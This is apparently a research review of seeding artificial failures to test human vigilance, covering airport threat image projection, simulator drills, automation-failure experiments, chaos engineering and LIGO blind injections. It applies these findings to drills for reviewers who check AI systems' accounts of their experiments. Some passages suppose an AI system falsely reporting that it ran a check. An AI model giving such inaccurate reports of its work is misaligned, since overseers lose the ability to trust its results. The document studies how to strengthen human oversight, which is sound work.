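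The 2025 estimates come from a statistical model of how image features affect one another, not from an experiment that changed one feature at a time. The images also came from older X-ray machines that show a bag from a single angle, and newer scanners that produce rotatable 3D images may have different flaws. Still, the difference between one point and ten is large, so an organiser with limited time should probably choose realistic places for planted errors before trying to perfect their appearance.

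### Does TIP keep screeners in practice?

Airports also use TIP to maintain screeners' skills. This seems reasonable because projected threats make targets less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. They also give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and some researchers expect that feedback to motivate screeners.

However, threats are still rare with TIP. At a rate of 2.9%, there is a 41% chance that the last 30 images contained no projected threat. The laboratory experiments that helped people used bursts in which targets were far more common, so they don't show that TIP works at its much lower rate.

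The rise in hit rates at Buser's airport has several possible explanations. Screeners might have improved through experience or other training, or the airport might have hired better people. Screeners might also have got used to the images. An average screener who stayed for all four years would have seen about 2,700 projected threats. The two libraries held about 2,000 images of 500 objects, so each image would have come up once or twice, and each object five or six times. Few people would memorise a picture they had seen twice, especially in a different bag each time, but screeners could well learn to recognise an object after five or six views, with the system telling them the answer each time. That skill is useful mainly if attackers use similar objects.

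The evidence for training away from the checkpoint is somewhat better. In a second experiment, Schwaninger and colleagues gave 200 screeners at five European sites a test that measured both hits and false alarms. The hours screeners had spent on computer-based training correlated at 0.63 with their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones. Keen or experienced screeners may have done more training, so the training itself may not explain all of the correlation. But the correlation is strong, and the test allowed for differences in criterion, which TIP scores at cabin checkpoints don't.

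One way to test whether TIP maintains screeners' skill is to switch it off and see whether they get worse. The United States has twice switched it off on a large scale, though not as an experiment. Officials first did so immediately after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because they worried that screeners would mistake projected threats for real ones and cause delays and panic. The TSA began to bring it back in October 2003. Then, between 2009 and 2012, some airports turned it off for long periods because it didn't work with their new X-ray machines.

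Neither GAO's 2005 report nor its 2016 report compares how well screeners detected threats with and without TIP, and none of the European studies described here includes a period without it. The first American shutdown would have been hard to study anyway. *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003) notes that the TSA was then collecting little information on how well screeners detected threats. The TSA did carry out 3,238 covert tests between September 2002 and September 2004, a period that includes the return of TIP, but GAO warned that the results couldn't be generalised even to the airports where the tests took place. The TSA was also changing its training and adding covert tests. The case for TIP as a way to maintain skill therefore depends mostly on laboratory experiments.

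A proper trial would turn TIP off for a random group of screeners for several months and then give all screeners covert tests. Suppose screeners with TIP found 79% of the test items and those without it found 74%. Researchers would need about 1,100 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A single airport would struggle to run that many, since Buser's airport took four years to produce about 1,200 usable tests. But the TSA was running about 6,500 local covert tests a year by 2016, which would be enough. The TSA had also already left screeners without TIP for years because of a software problem, though some people might object to doing so for an experiment.

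A trial of this kind could also show whether TIP does any harm. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it projected nothing. That would be dangerous, because something that looks like a gun may be a real one if the system didn't project it. The researchers suggest frequent covert tests as a remedy, since these give screeners some experience of real objects.

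### The American covert tests of 2015

TIP covers only one part of airport security. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials confirmed the figure, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). Zenko recounts in *How Not to Red Team* that the department's inspector general later told Congress the testers had no specialised background or training.

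Fortune (2015) reported that in one of the tests, a tester set off a metal detector, but the officers who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. TIP plants threats only in X-ray images, so an airport could have excellent TIP scores even if its officers are bad at searching people.

As GAO noted in 2016, the testers were also probing the technology and procedures at checkpoints, so the result doesn't mean that American screeners missed 95% of the weapons on their screens. If a scanner doesn't pick up an object, or the rules allow a passenger to skip a check, the officer may never have a chance to find it. The 95% can't be compared with a miss rate from TIP without a breakdown of where each attempt succeeded. Nor can it be compared with the results from Buser's airport, because that study left out items hidden on people's bodies.

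Covert tests involve the whole checkpoint, but there are too few of them to assess individual screeners. Buser and colleagues had an average of about 2.5 covert tests per screener, compared with more than 1,000 projected threats from the months around those tests. A screener who misses one real item in two tests may be careless or may have had a difficult bag. Managers can learn more by combining test results across a checkpoint and recording where each failure happened.

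Covert tests also stop working if the screeners know who the testers are. The TSA had airports run their own tests with local volunteers, and in 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse against the contractor's testers than against the local ones. TSA officials suspected that some of the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was difficult to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise, and one small airport resorted to new employees, members of the National Guard and FBI staff. The gap between the two sets of results narrowed after the TSA began discussing the findings with airports more often.

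## Practising rare failures in pilot and nuclear operator simulators

Airlines and nuclear power stations plant failures in simulators, where a crew's mistakes can't hurt anyone. Shutting down an airliner's engine with passengers on board, or draining the coolant from a working reactor, would be too dangerous a way to test a crew. Airport checkpoints can be tested during normal operation because a tester can carry a fake bomb through without endangering anyone.

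These crews also have more to do than a baggage screener, who reports a suspicious bag for colleagues to search. A crew has to notice a problem, work out what it is and deal with it. Training can improve one of these steps without improving the others, so it matters which step an experiment measured.

### How an instructor plants a failure

A full flight simulator is a copy of a cockpit on a moving platform, with working controls and a computer-generated view outside. A nuclear plant's simulator is a copy of its control room. In both, an instructor at a separate console chooses malfunctions, such as a failed engine or a stuck valve, from a list. The instructor can start a malfunction by hand or set it to begin at a certain time, speed or altitude.

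The timing of a failure can change what the crew should do. Researchers at Delft University of Technology had pilots fly a simulated twin-engine aircraft that they couldn't keep straight on one engine below about 80 knots. The pilot had to abandon the take-off if an engine failed at 65 knots on the runway, but keep climbing if it failed at 270 feet. A pilot who knows beforehand that the engine will fail at 65 knots doesn't have to notice the failure or decide how to respond.

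Because the simulator records every control movement, an organiser can score each step separately. The Delft researchers timed how long each pilot took to name the failed part, recorded the throttle settings, and noted whether the pilot landed on the runway. In routine training, an instructor usually grades the crew against a standard. Examiners at nuclear plants decide beforehand which tasks are critical, then check whether the crew completed them.

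Afterwards, the instructor and crew go over what happened. The instructor can reset the simulator to the moment before the failure and let the crew try again. The instructor can also reveal every answer, because the crew know all the failures were artificial.

### How often crews must practise

US airline captains must pass a proficiency check every 12 months. They must also have passed a check or completed a simulator course within the previous six months. Other airline pilots need a check or simulator training at least every 12 months. The standard events include an engine failure during take-off, a landing with an engine out and recovery from a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

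Many US airlines use an alternative called the Advanced Qualification Program, which lets them design their own schedule with the regulator's approval. In its "first look" method, the crew fly certain manoeuvres before any briefing or practice in that session, so the airline can see how much skill they have kept since last time. The airline trains them afterwards, which keeps measurement separate from training even though both happen on the same visit.

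European rules normally require airlines to check their pilots every six months, but an airline can adopt evidence-based training instead, usually with two modules a year. In each module, pilots are first evaluated during a realistic flight, then practise particular manoeuvres, and then work through scenarios meant for learning. Airlines choose the events using data from accidents, incidents and earlier training, so that pilots don't just repeat a fixed list.

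According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, there is a fixed list of 27 operations and failures, and licensed nuclear operators must practise those that apply to their plant. Operators follow a requalification programme that lasts no more than 24 months and then starts again. They take a comprehensive written examination in each programme and an operating test every year.

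| How often | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Every year (12 items)** | Starting up and shutting down the reactor; loss of coolant; loss of electrical power; loss of feedwater |
| **Every two years (15 items)** | Control rods in the wrong position; a broken main steam line; failure of a nuclear instrument; a fault in an automatic system that affects the reactor's power |

Operators can use a simulator for anything on the list that they don't do at the plant. A plant can also replace the list with a training programme based on a systematic analysis of the job, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it. If an operator fails the examination or the test, the NRC can require more training before they return to work. NRC inspectors normally watch a training session every quarter, according to an agency inspection procedure.

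The simulator has to respond as the real plant would. Its owner must keep testing it for as long as it is in use and correct any differences from the plant. When trainees use it for practice required for a licence, its reactor model must match the plant's most recent load of fuel. Maintaining a model of the whole system takes more work than testing airport baggage screeners, which only requires adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag.

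These rules may change, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The NRC's March 2026 schedule, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, included a proposed rule for June 2026 affecting the part of the code that covers operators' licences. Anyone copying the intervals would need to check the latest version. The regulation gives no reason why operators practise a loss of feedwater every year but a broken steam line only every two years, so the intervals are weak evidence about how fast people forget.

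### Familiar failures that arrive unexpectedly

Pilots sometimes handle real emergencies much worse than their training records suggest. In June 2009, an Air France airliner over the Atlantic lost reliable airspeed readings for less than a minute. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. All 228 people on board died. The two co-pilots at the controls had practised handling unreliable airspeed readings, but not at cruising altitude.

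The NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether routine training prepares pilots for failures they don't expect (*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, 2015). In a realistic simulator, they gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots three events that pilots have to practise regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each event both as it is usually presented in training and in a less predictable form.

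The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when the events came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events came unexpectedly. Casner, Geven and Williams concluded that routine sessions gave pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a response but little in recognising the problem and choosing how to respond.

The circumstances of the events changed along with their predictability, so some of the unexpected versions may have been harder for reasons other than surprise. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) kept the task closer to constant. They had airline pilots recover from both expected and unexpected stalls, and the pilots had more trouble following the recovery procedure when surprised. A pilot's score in an announced exercise therefore overestimates how well the pilot would do in the air, just as the radiologists in Boston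 did better in a test session than in the clinic.

Experiments with nuclear crews suggest that misleading evidence can impair performance in a similar way. The International HRA Empirical Study used a simulator in Halden, Norway, to compare methods of human reliability analysis (HRA), which predict operators' mistakes. Fourteen licensed crews each dealt with two versions of a leak in a steam generator, where radioactive water escapes into the steam system. In the simple version, 13 crews isolated the leaking generator within the 20 minutes allowed. In the other version, a steam line broke first and the usual radiation readings were missing. Half the crews took longer than the 25 minutes allowed.

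Every crew had trained for leaks of this kind. The main difference was that the leak was harder to recognise, because the crew had to explain confusing readings before they could choose the right procedure. A drill that always presents a failure with its textbook symptoms won't reveal this weakness in diagnosis.

### Unpredictable and varied practice

Landman's group later used the twin-engine simulator in Delft to test whether better practice could help. Twenty airline pilots, most of whom normally flew jets, each practised 14 short runs with an engine or rudder failure, which took about half an hour of flying.

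Ten pilots had predictable practice. Before each pair of runs, the researchers told them what would fail and how to respond. These pilots flew all the runs with one kind of failure before moving on to the next, and often repeated the same run. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. The failures came in a mixed order, at different times and on different sides of the aircraft, and the researchers varied the wind, turbulence and visibility. After the first run of each pair, the researchers explained to this second group what had failed and how to respond.

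Then all the pilots faced a new problem. During take-off from a different airport, the right engine gradually lost most of its power. Later the rudder lost most of its effect, and the pilots had to work out for themselves how to land. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air.

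The difference is very large and unlikely to be due to chance. The groups performed similarly in a manual flying test and in another surprise test, in which the airspeed indicator gave false readings, so it is less likely that the varied group simply contained better pilots. The difference remained significant after excluding three pilots in the varied group who had briefly lost control during practice and may have learned more from that than from the variety.

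Varied practice improved how pilots dealt with the failures, but there is little evidence that it made them notice failures sooner. In the final test, the varied group took 22 seconds on average to name the engine failure and the predictable group 20.5. The varied group appeared quicker to name the rudder failure, but so few pilots named it correctly that the difference could be chance. The varied group also did no better at finding the fault in the airspeed indicator, which they had not practised. The experiment therefore supports varied training much more strongly for responding to familiar kinds of problem in new circumstances than for detecting problems.

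The varied group also took longer to identify failures during practice. An instructor who judged the two methods by those results might have chosen the one that produced more crashes later. The same could happen in a drill for reviewers, because organisers like to see scores rise from one session to the next. They should compare methods by using a later test that contains new errors.

The experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasted, since the final test took place on the same day. The researchers changed both unpredictability and variety, so they couldn't separate their effects. Something also failed in every practice run, so they couldn't see whether the pilots had become more likely to abandon a normal take-off.

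### Training with automation that fails

Engineers and pilots often rely on automated systems to diagnose faults. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied what happens when such a system is unreliable. Volunteers monitored the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, which could develop faults such as a leaking valve. An automated assistant raised an alarm when it detected a fault, gave a diagnosis and recommended what to do. Volunteers could check the diagnosis by clicking on readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The software recorded every click, so the researchers could tell who had accepted a diagnosis without checking the readings.

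In an early experiment with 24 people, some volunteers received wrong diagnoses from an automated assistant during training. They checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than volunteers who had only heard that it could fail. But 21% of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

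Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied missing alarms instead. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. They warned all the students that the diagnostic assistant could fail. For half of the students, it also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training. After each 20-minute unit, the researchers gave the students a count of the faults they had detected. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the assistant missed two faults and, at the end, gave one wrong diagnosis.

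When the assistant first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missing alarms in training. The trained group had also been looking at about a third more readings per minute while everything seemed normal. The groups were small, but this is good evidence that experiencing a failure can improve detection much more than a verbal warning does.

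The advantage disappeared when the assistant missed a second fault. By then the other group had also experienced a missing alarm, and only 22% of them overlooked the second fault. One failure during the work seems to have taught them about as much as the training had. The training would still be valuable where the first failure could be a disaster, but less so where people can safely learn from their first mistake.

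Training with alarm failures also did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis at the end. About 74% of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had learned not to assume that no alarm meant no fault did not check the assistant's diagnoses any more carefully. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every important function.

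Later work suggests that this gap can persist after training. In one experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours with an assistant that either was reliable, gave wrong diagnoses or missed faults. A week later, they all faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults relied far too heavily on the assistant when it gave a wrong diagnosis. This fits the visual-search experiments in which planting one kind of target improved detection only of that kind.

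### Checking more without noticing more

The Berlin experiments show why it would be a mistake for an organiser to use the amount of checking as a measure of detection, even though logs make it easy to record which readings an operator opened or which files a reviewer read.

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 students followed the assistant's first wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had not checked all the necessary readings. The other 11 had checked them all and still accepted a diagnosis that the readings contradicted. Students who caught the mistake spent much longer on the contradictory readings than on readings in earlier faults. Those who had checked the readings but missed the mistake didn't slow down.

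The second experiment helped explain this. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven of the 88 students had accepted it, six of them without finishing their checks. Of the five who had finished, four couldn't correctly recall the readings, and three of those four remembered a normal gas flow when the reading had been far below normal. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but accepted it anyway.

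A reviewer could do the same with an AI system's explanation of its own experiment. She might open the right file, expect to find what the system has described, and read a line that contradicts it without noticing. Requiring her to open every file wouldn't prevent this, though it would catch reviewers who skip steps. Asking her to write down what a value is before she sees what the system reports might be more useful, although the Berlin researchers didn't test that.

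The second experiment also tested how long one failure keeps people careful. Half the students were given a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. They then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. The numbers who accepted the final wrong diagnosis were as follows.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No earlier wrong diagnosis** | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
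| **One earlier wrong diagnosis** | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

Overall, an early failure reduced the share who made the mistake from about 20% to 5%, but nearly all of that difference came from the shorter session. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, almost the same number of people made the mistake with or without an early failure. These counts are too small to show whether the benefit faded or lasted.

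The effect on checking did last for the whole session. In the two-hour groups, students who had experienced an early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify the correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others. Their trust in the assistant fell sharply after the first failure and then slowly recovered, but they kept checking. This is encouraging given Bainbridge's objection that faked failures destroy operators' trust, because people can apparently regain trust without becoming careless. However, the students' assistant really did fail, and nobody later told them that an organiser had arranged it.

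### How quickly emergency skills fade

A single day's experiment can't show how often people need to practise, but a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, found that performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that depended on accuracy than on those that depended on speed. Reviewing an experiment is a mental task that depends on accuracy, so the skill probably fades relatively quickly.

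*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where they were without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

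That last result is only a correlation, and pilots who understand less about navigation may also pay less attention to it. But the result fits Bainbridge's argument that skills fade when people only monitor a machine.

The NRC requires power reactor operators to train regularly and, to keep an active licence, to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to normal duty. Regular shifts keep operators familiar with the plant but hardly ever include a serious accident, so operators still need the simulator.

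None of this gives an interval that an organiser can copy for reviewers, so it would be better to measure the decline. After an initial training session, the organiser could randomly assign reviewers to return after one, three or six months and start each return visit with a first look. If scores are much lower after six months than after three, six months is too long. Each reviewer should get different errors of equal difficulty.

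### Unannounced failures and a debrief

An instructor can hide what will fail and when, but crews still know that a training session will contain failures. The pilots in Delft rated even the final test's events as only moderately surprising, at about three on a scale from one to five. An organiser can reduce this expectation by including long stretches, or whole sessions, in which nothing goes wrong. The organiser can also use these periods to count false alarms, such as a crew shutting down a healthy engine.

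Surprise is also hard to repeat. In the experiment with missing alarms, the share of untrained students who overlooked a fault fell from 80% to 22% after one failure. The organiser can therefore get one clean measurement of each person's response to a first failure, and probably no more for some time. If a drill surprises 20 reviewers once each and 16 find the error, the true hit rate could be between about 58% and 92%. This result helps the organiser decide whether the team has a serious problem, but it can't identify the weakest reviewer. People also warn their colleagues, so the organiser should test everyone at about the same time or use several different errors.

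The debrief should come after the measurement, as in a first look. It should cover how the person could have recognised the failure as well as what they should have done about it. Pilots in Casner, Geven and Williams's experiment already knew the right responses, but many needed practice in working out which one applied. In a debrief, a reviewer might go back through an experiment to find the first result that should have seemed odd.

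Simulators have several advantages over live seeding. An organiser can plant a failure that would be catastrophic in real work, let people experience what happens if they miss it, and give everyone exactly the same event. The organiser also knows the full state of the simulated system, so they don't need to investigate whether an unexpected alarm was correct. Companies that run large computer systems rehearse outages in exercises called game days for some of the same reasons.

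Live seeding is better than simulator sessions at measuring what people do on an ordinary day, when they are tired, have other work waiting and don't expect a test. It can also test them much more often. An airline pilot who visits the simulator twice a year and faces five failures each time gets ten a year, compared with roughly 700 projected threats for the average screener at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied. A pilot whose real success rate is 80% would score 50% or lower on ten failures about 3% of the time by chance.

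The boundary between simulator training and live seeding is less clear for reviewers who work at a computer. An organiser can copy an old experiment, add a bug and give it to a reviewer in a training session, which makes a cheap and very realistic simulator. If the organiser puts the same copy in the reviewer's normal queue, it becomes live seeding. The reviewer no longer expects an error, but the organiser has to make sure nobody uses the experiment's result.

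## Causing failures in running systems (chaos engineering)

Companies that run large online services deliberately cause failures in systems that customers are using, a practice called chaos engineering. They have therefore had to learn how to keep an artificial failure from doing real harm. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues at Netflix, 2017) defines the practice as experimenting on a distributed system, one that runs on many connected computers, to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in real use.

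Unlike threat image projection, which tests whether a screener notices a projected gun, stopping a server mostly tests whether the other servers can carry on without it.

### From Chaos Monkey to a set of principles

Netflix's Chaos Monkey, an early tool of this kind, shut down randomly chosen virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer) while they were serving customers. It ran only during working hours, so engineers could respond quickly if a service failed. Netflix described it publicly in 2011, according to *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2025).

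Netflix deliberately caused failures to change how its engineers designed software. Any machine could fail on an ordinary weekday, so every team had a strong reason to write services that survived the loss. Basiri and colleagues report that all the company's engineers came to do this routinely. This benefit doesn't require anyone to be surprised or to stay alert. A laboratory might get something similar if planted data leaks persuaded its researchers to write an automatic check for leaks, although leaks of that kind would then no longer test the reviewers.

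Netflix went on to cause larger failures. Once a month it ran an exercise called Chaos Kong, which simulated the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud. Netflix couldn't switch off Amazon's computers, so it redirected that region's customers to other regions, as if theirs had gone offline.

The 2017 article sets out four principles. Engineers should predict how a measure of the system's normal behaviour will respond, cause events that could really happen, experiment on the live system, and automate the experiments so that they run continuously. The 2019 version of *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, an online statement, adds a fifth principle, which is to minimise the "blast radius", meaning the harm an experiment can do.

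### One experiment, step by step

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from Netflix to explain the software that runs chaos experiments. In the example, engineers want to know what happens to the rest of the system if the service that records where each customer stopped watching a video fails.

The engineers first need a measure of normal behaviour, and Netflix uses the number of videos that customers successfully start each second. That number follows a predictable pattern over the day, and it falls when people can't watch. The engineers hypothesise that it will stay normal without the bookmark service, because customers should still be able to start a video, even if they have to find their place again.

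The software randomly picks 1% of users to experience the failure and another 1% as a control group, and sets up a small, identical group of servers for each. It tags every request from the first group so that any call to the bookmark service returns an error. The service keeps working for everyone else. To test a stopped server instead, engineers would shut one down and watch the same measure.

Netflix's usual monitoring data lag by about five minutes, which is too slow if customers are suffering. A separate program therefore counts successful and failed video starts every second, and the experiment ends early if too many customers can't watch. Afterwards the software removes the extra servers, stops the artificial errors and compares the two groups. If customers without bookmarks started fewer videos, the engineers have found a weakness, and they can repeat the experiment after fixing it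 to check that the fix worked.

The control group makes this a much better experiment than breaking something and watching, because video starts also rise and fall for other reasons. But small effects are hard to detect in small groups. Suppose each group tries to start 100,000 videos and 0.01% of attempts normally fail. The control group would have about 10 failures. If losing the bookmark service doubled the failure rate, the other group would have about 20, and that difference could still be due to chance. Organisers of live seeding face the same trade-off, since planting fewer errors reduces the risk to real work but makes the hit rate less certain.

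### Limiting the damage

Netflix runs its experiments only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Concurrent experiments can together affect no more than 5% of traffic in any of its three regions, and none can run while engineers are moving customers away from a region in trouble. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a tool that can also stop experiments automatically. AWS advises users to choose a measure to protect and a threshold at which the experiment ends.

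Google relies more on people. *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), Google's account of its disaster-recovery tests, describes a technical team that reviews every test and a command centre that monitors them all. Every test must have a plan for reversing it. Google also exempts services it already knows would fail, because causing an outage would only confirm a known fault. This is sensible for finding faults, but a similar exemption would bias a measurement of reviewers, because leaving out those expected to do badly would make the team's hit rate look too high.

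These precautions don't always work. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an exercise that caused a real outage. To find out which services had hidden dependencies on a test database, engineers blocked access to that database, which was one of a hundred. Within minutes, people inside and outside Google lost access to important systems. The engineers abandoned the test and tried to reverse the change, but this failed because they had never tried the reversal in a test environment. They restored access within an hour using a method they had tested before.

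Google had reviewed this exercise thoroughly and thought its scope was narrow. The engineers had limited how much they blocked, but they didn't know how much depended on it. A planted error could spread in the same way if many later experiments used the one containing it as a baseline. An organiser should find out who will use a result before planting an error in it, and should rehearse removing the error, just as Google now tests its reversal procedures before exercises on this scale.

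### Exercises that test people

The bookmark experiment tests whether software can handle a failure without human help. Other exercises test whether staff can work out what has failed and restore it.

Amazon began running such exercises, called game days, in the early 2000s. Jesse Robbins, who designed them, had trained as a firefighter. He told staff months in advance that a data centre would go down, but not which one or exactly when, and then had the power cut for real. Staff were expected to use that time to remove weaknesses. The warning probably made Amazon's systems safer before anything failed, but it also made the exercise a poor measure of how the company would cope with an unexpected disaster.

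Google started its disaster-recovery programme in 2006 with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. By 2012 the programme had become an annual event lasting several days and involving hundreds of staff. Google stops some experts and leaders from taking part, to see whether everyone else can manage without them.

One scenario was an earthquake that cut off Google's headquarters in California. The company had a written plan for communicating in an emergency, but in the first exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the plan, and Google learned that the call could hold only 40. Another exercise simulated a long power cut at a data centre. Staff had to buy diesel for the generators without the managers who normally approved spending. Nobody knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, and an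 employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

The rise from one person to more than 100 is good evidence that people learned where the plan was, but weaker evidence that they got better at handling emergencies. The second exercise tested the same plan, and staff had good reason to look it up after the first.

### Outages are easier to notice than wrong results

When a data centre loses power, alarms go off and customers complain, so these exercises mostly test what people do once they know something is wrong. A wrong experimental result may not set off any alarm. For example, if test data leak into a model's training set, the model's measured accuracy usually goes up, which looks like good news. A team that recovers from every outage within minutes could still be bad at finding such a leak.

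Servers are also easier to test repeatedly than people, because people can remember earlier tests. Engineers can cause the same failure every day and compare the results.

A few exercises come closer to planting errors for reviewers. The organisers of a game day described in O'Reilly's *Real Breaking* simulated human error by falsely saying they had done a step, such as starting replication, which keeps a second copy of a database up to date. Skipping it may cause no obvious problem until somebody needs the copy, so a colleague has to check the claim to discover the error. A reviewer has the same task when an AI system reports that it ran a check. The organisers also told the exhausted team that the exercise was over while deciding in a private channel to test the backup systems. That is more like live seeding, because the team had stopped expecting failures.

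Dave Rensin, a director of engineering at Google, proposed similar tests of organisations in a 2019 talk. One of them, "Liar Liar", would test whether information flowing through a company is reliable, according to Plushcap's *Chaos Engineering for People Systems*. The proposal is not evidence that such a test works.

### Adapting the method to reviewers

A written hypothesis is easy to adopt in a reviewer drill. Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025), in *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, recommend that teams agree on their hypotheses before an experiment and not change them afterwards. The organiser of a drill might write that reviewers will report at least 16 of 20 planted errors before anybody uses the results. The organiser should also define beforehand what counts as a report. Otherwise, a scorer who knows the answer may be tempted to count a vague comment such as "these numbers look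 high" as a hit.

An automatic stop is harder to copy. Netflix can stop an experiment within seconds because harm shows up in the number of videos customers start. A planted error that escapes the drill may produce no such signal, and might even improve the measure everyone is watching. The organiser needs a deadline for revealing every planted error, whether or not the reviewer has found it. Somebody also needs the authority to end the drill immediately, for instance if a colleague is about to publish an affected result.

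Netflix's engineers change its systems hundreds of times a day, so they trust the results of old experiments less over time. A hit rate also becomes outdated when new reviewers join or when a laboratory switches to an AI system that makes different mistakes, and the organiser should then repeat the drill.

### How good is the evidence?

The accounts of Netflix, Amazon and Google come from people who worked there. These accounts are credible about what happened, especially where they admit mistakes, but companies choose which exercises to publicise. *Weathering the Unexpected* admits that Google's tests have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. It doesn't say how many tests Google ran or how many caused outages, so outside readers can't use it to calculate how risky a test is.

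Literature reviews haven't filled this gap. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 96 sources published between 2016 and April 2024, 49 of them academic. The most common kind of academic paper proposed a new tool or technique, typically without fully testing whether it works. The review lists benefits such as better coordination between teams, but takes these largely from descriptions of what chaos engineering is supposed to do. It also found little empirical research on how teams learn the necessary skills or manage the costs.

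Fossati and colleagues examined 50 sources by practitioners, 32 of them from companies that sell chaos engineering tools and so have an interest in making the practice look useful. Only 16 sources discussed experiments on live systems as an important part of the method, and some practitioners preferred a realistic test copy because it was safer. Only ten sources gave much attention to communication and collaboration between people.

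In a 2025 study, Owotogbe and colleagues examined chaos engineering practice in 1,275 public software projects on GitHub. Network problems and stopped machines made up about 75% of the 2,410 artificial faults they found. Faults inside the application, such as an error that the program doesn't handle, made up less than 3%. These figures suggest that engineers have little experience of planting errors that leave a program running normally but make its answer wrong, although companies may do different things in private, and Netflix's own tool does cause faults inside applications. The study also lists a 2026 review of 103 peer-reviewed papers, which traces how the field developed rather than measuring its benefits.

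There is good evidence that causing failures can expose hidden weaknesses, because a single case is enough to show it. Google, for example, found that its conference call couldn't hold more than 40 people. None of these reviews describes a trial that shows whether companies that cause failures on purpose have fewer outages.

A large company could test whether regular experiments prevent serious outages by randomly choosing which of its services undergo them and then counting the outages in all of its services. If each service normally had one serious outage a year and the experiments prevented a quarter of them, the company would need about 220 services in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. It may need even more because services depend on one another. One failure can affect several services at once, and a repair prompted by an experiment on one service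 could also protect services in the other group.

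## Hiding false signals from research teams in physics

Some physicists have let colleagues plant false signals in their experiments, partly to find out how they would handle an apparent discovery. The best-known cases come from LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States, and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy. Physicists use them to look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that Einstein predicted and that were first detected directly in 2015.

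Unlike a reviewer, who should report a planted error as a flaw, LIGO's analysts were supposed to find the planted signal and treat it as real, because nothing in the data they were allowed to see showed that it was planted.

### How LIGO faked a gravitational wave

Each LIGO detector sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms with a mirror at the end of each. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms by slightly different amounts. A small team imitated this by using magnets to push a mirror about a billionth of a billionth of a metre. The false signal went through the same electronics, alerts and analysis as a real one would. Physicists call this a blind injection if the analysts don't know about it.

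The MIT physicist Erik Katsavounidis described LIGO-Virgo's rules for hiding false signals in a talk (Katsavounidis, 2021, *LIGO-Virgo “firedrills”*). Three or four people chose the signals and recorded them in a sealed "envelope". They could inject several signals or none, so the analysts couldn't assume that a promising candidate was fake. If the envelope was empty, the collaboration would submit its finished paper unchanged.

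Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, who worked on the analysis, recalled in Nautilus that about five people knew about the injection in 2010 and that many senior managers did not. The injections left traces in certain data channels, which everyone else promised not to open. Secrecy therefore depended on their keeping that promise, but the collaboration could later check exactly what the injection team had done.

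### Two signals in 2007

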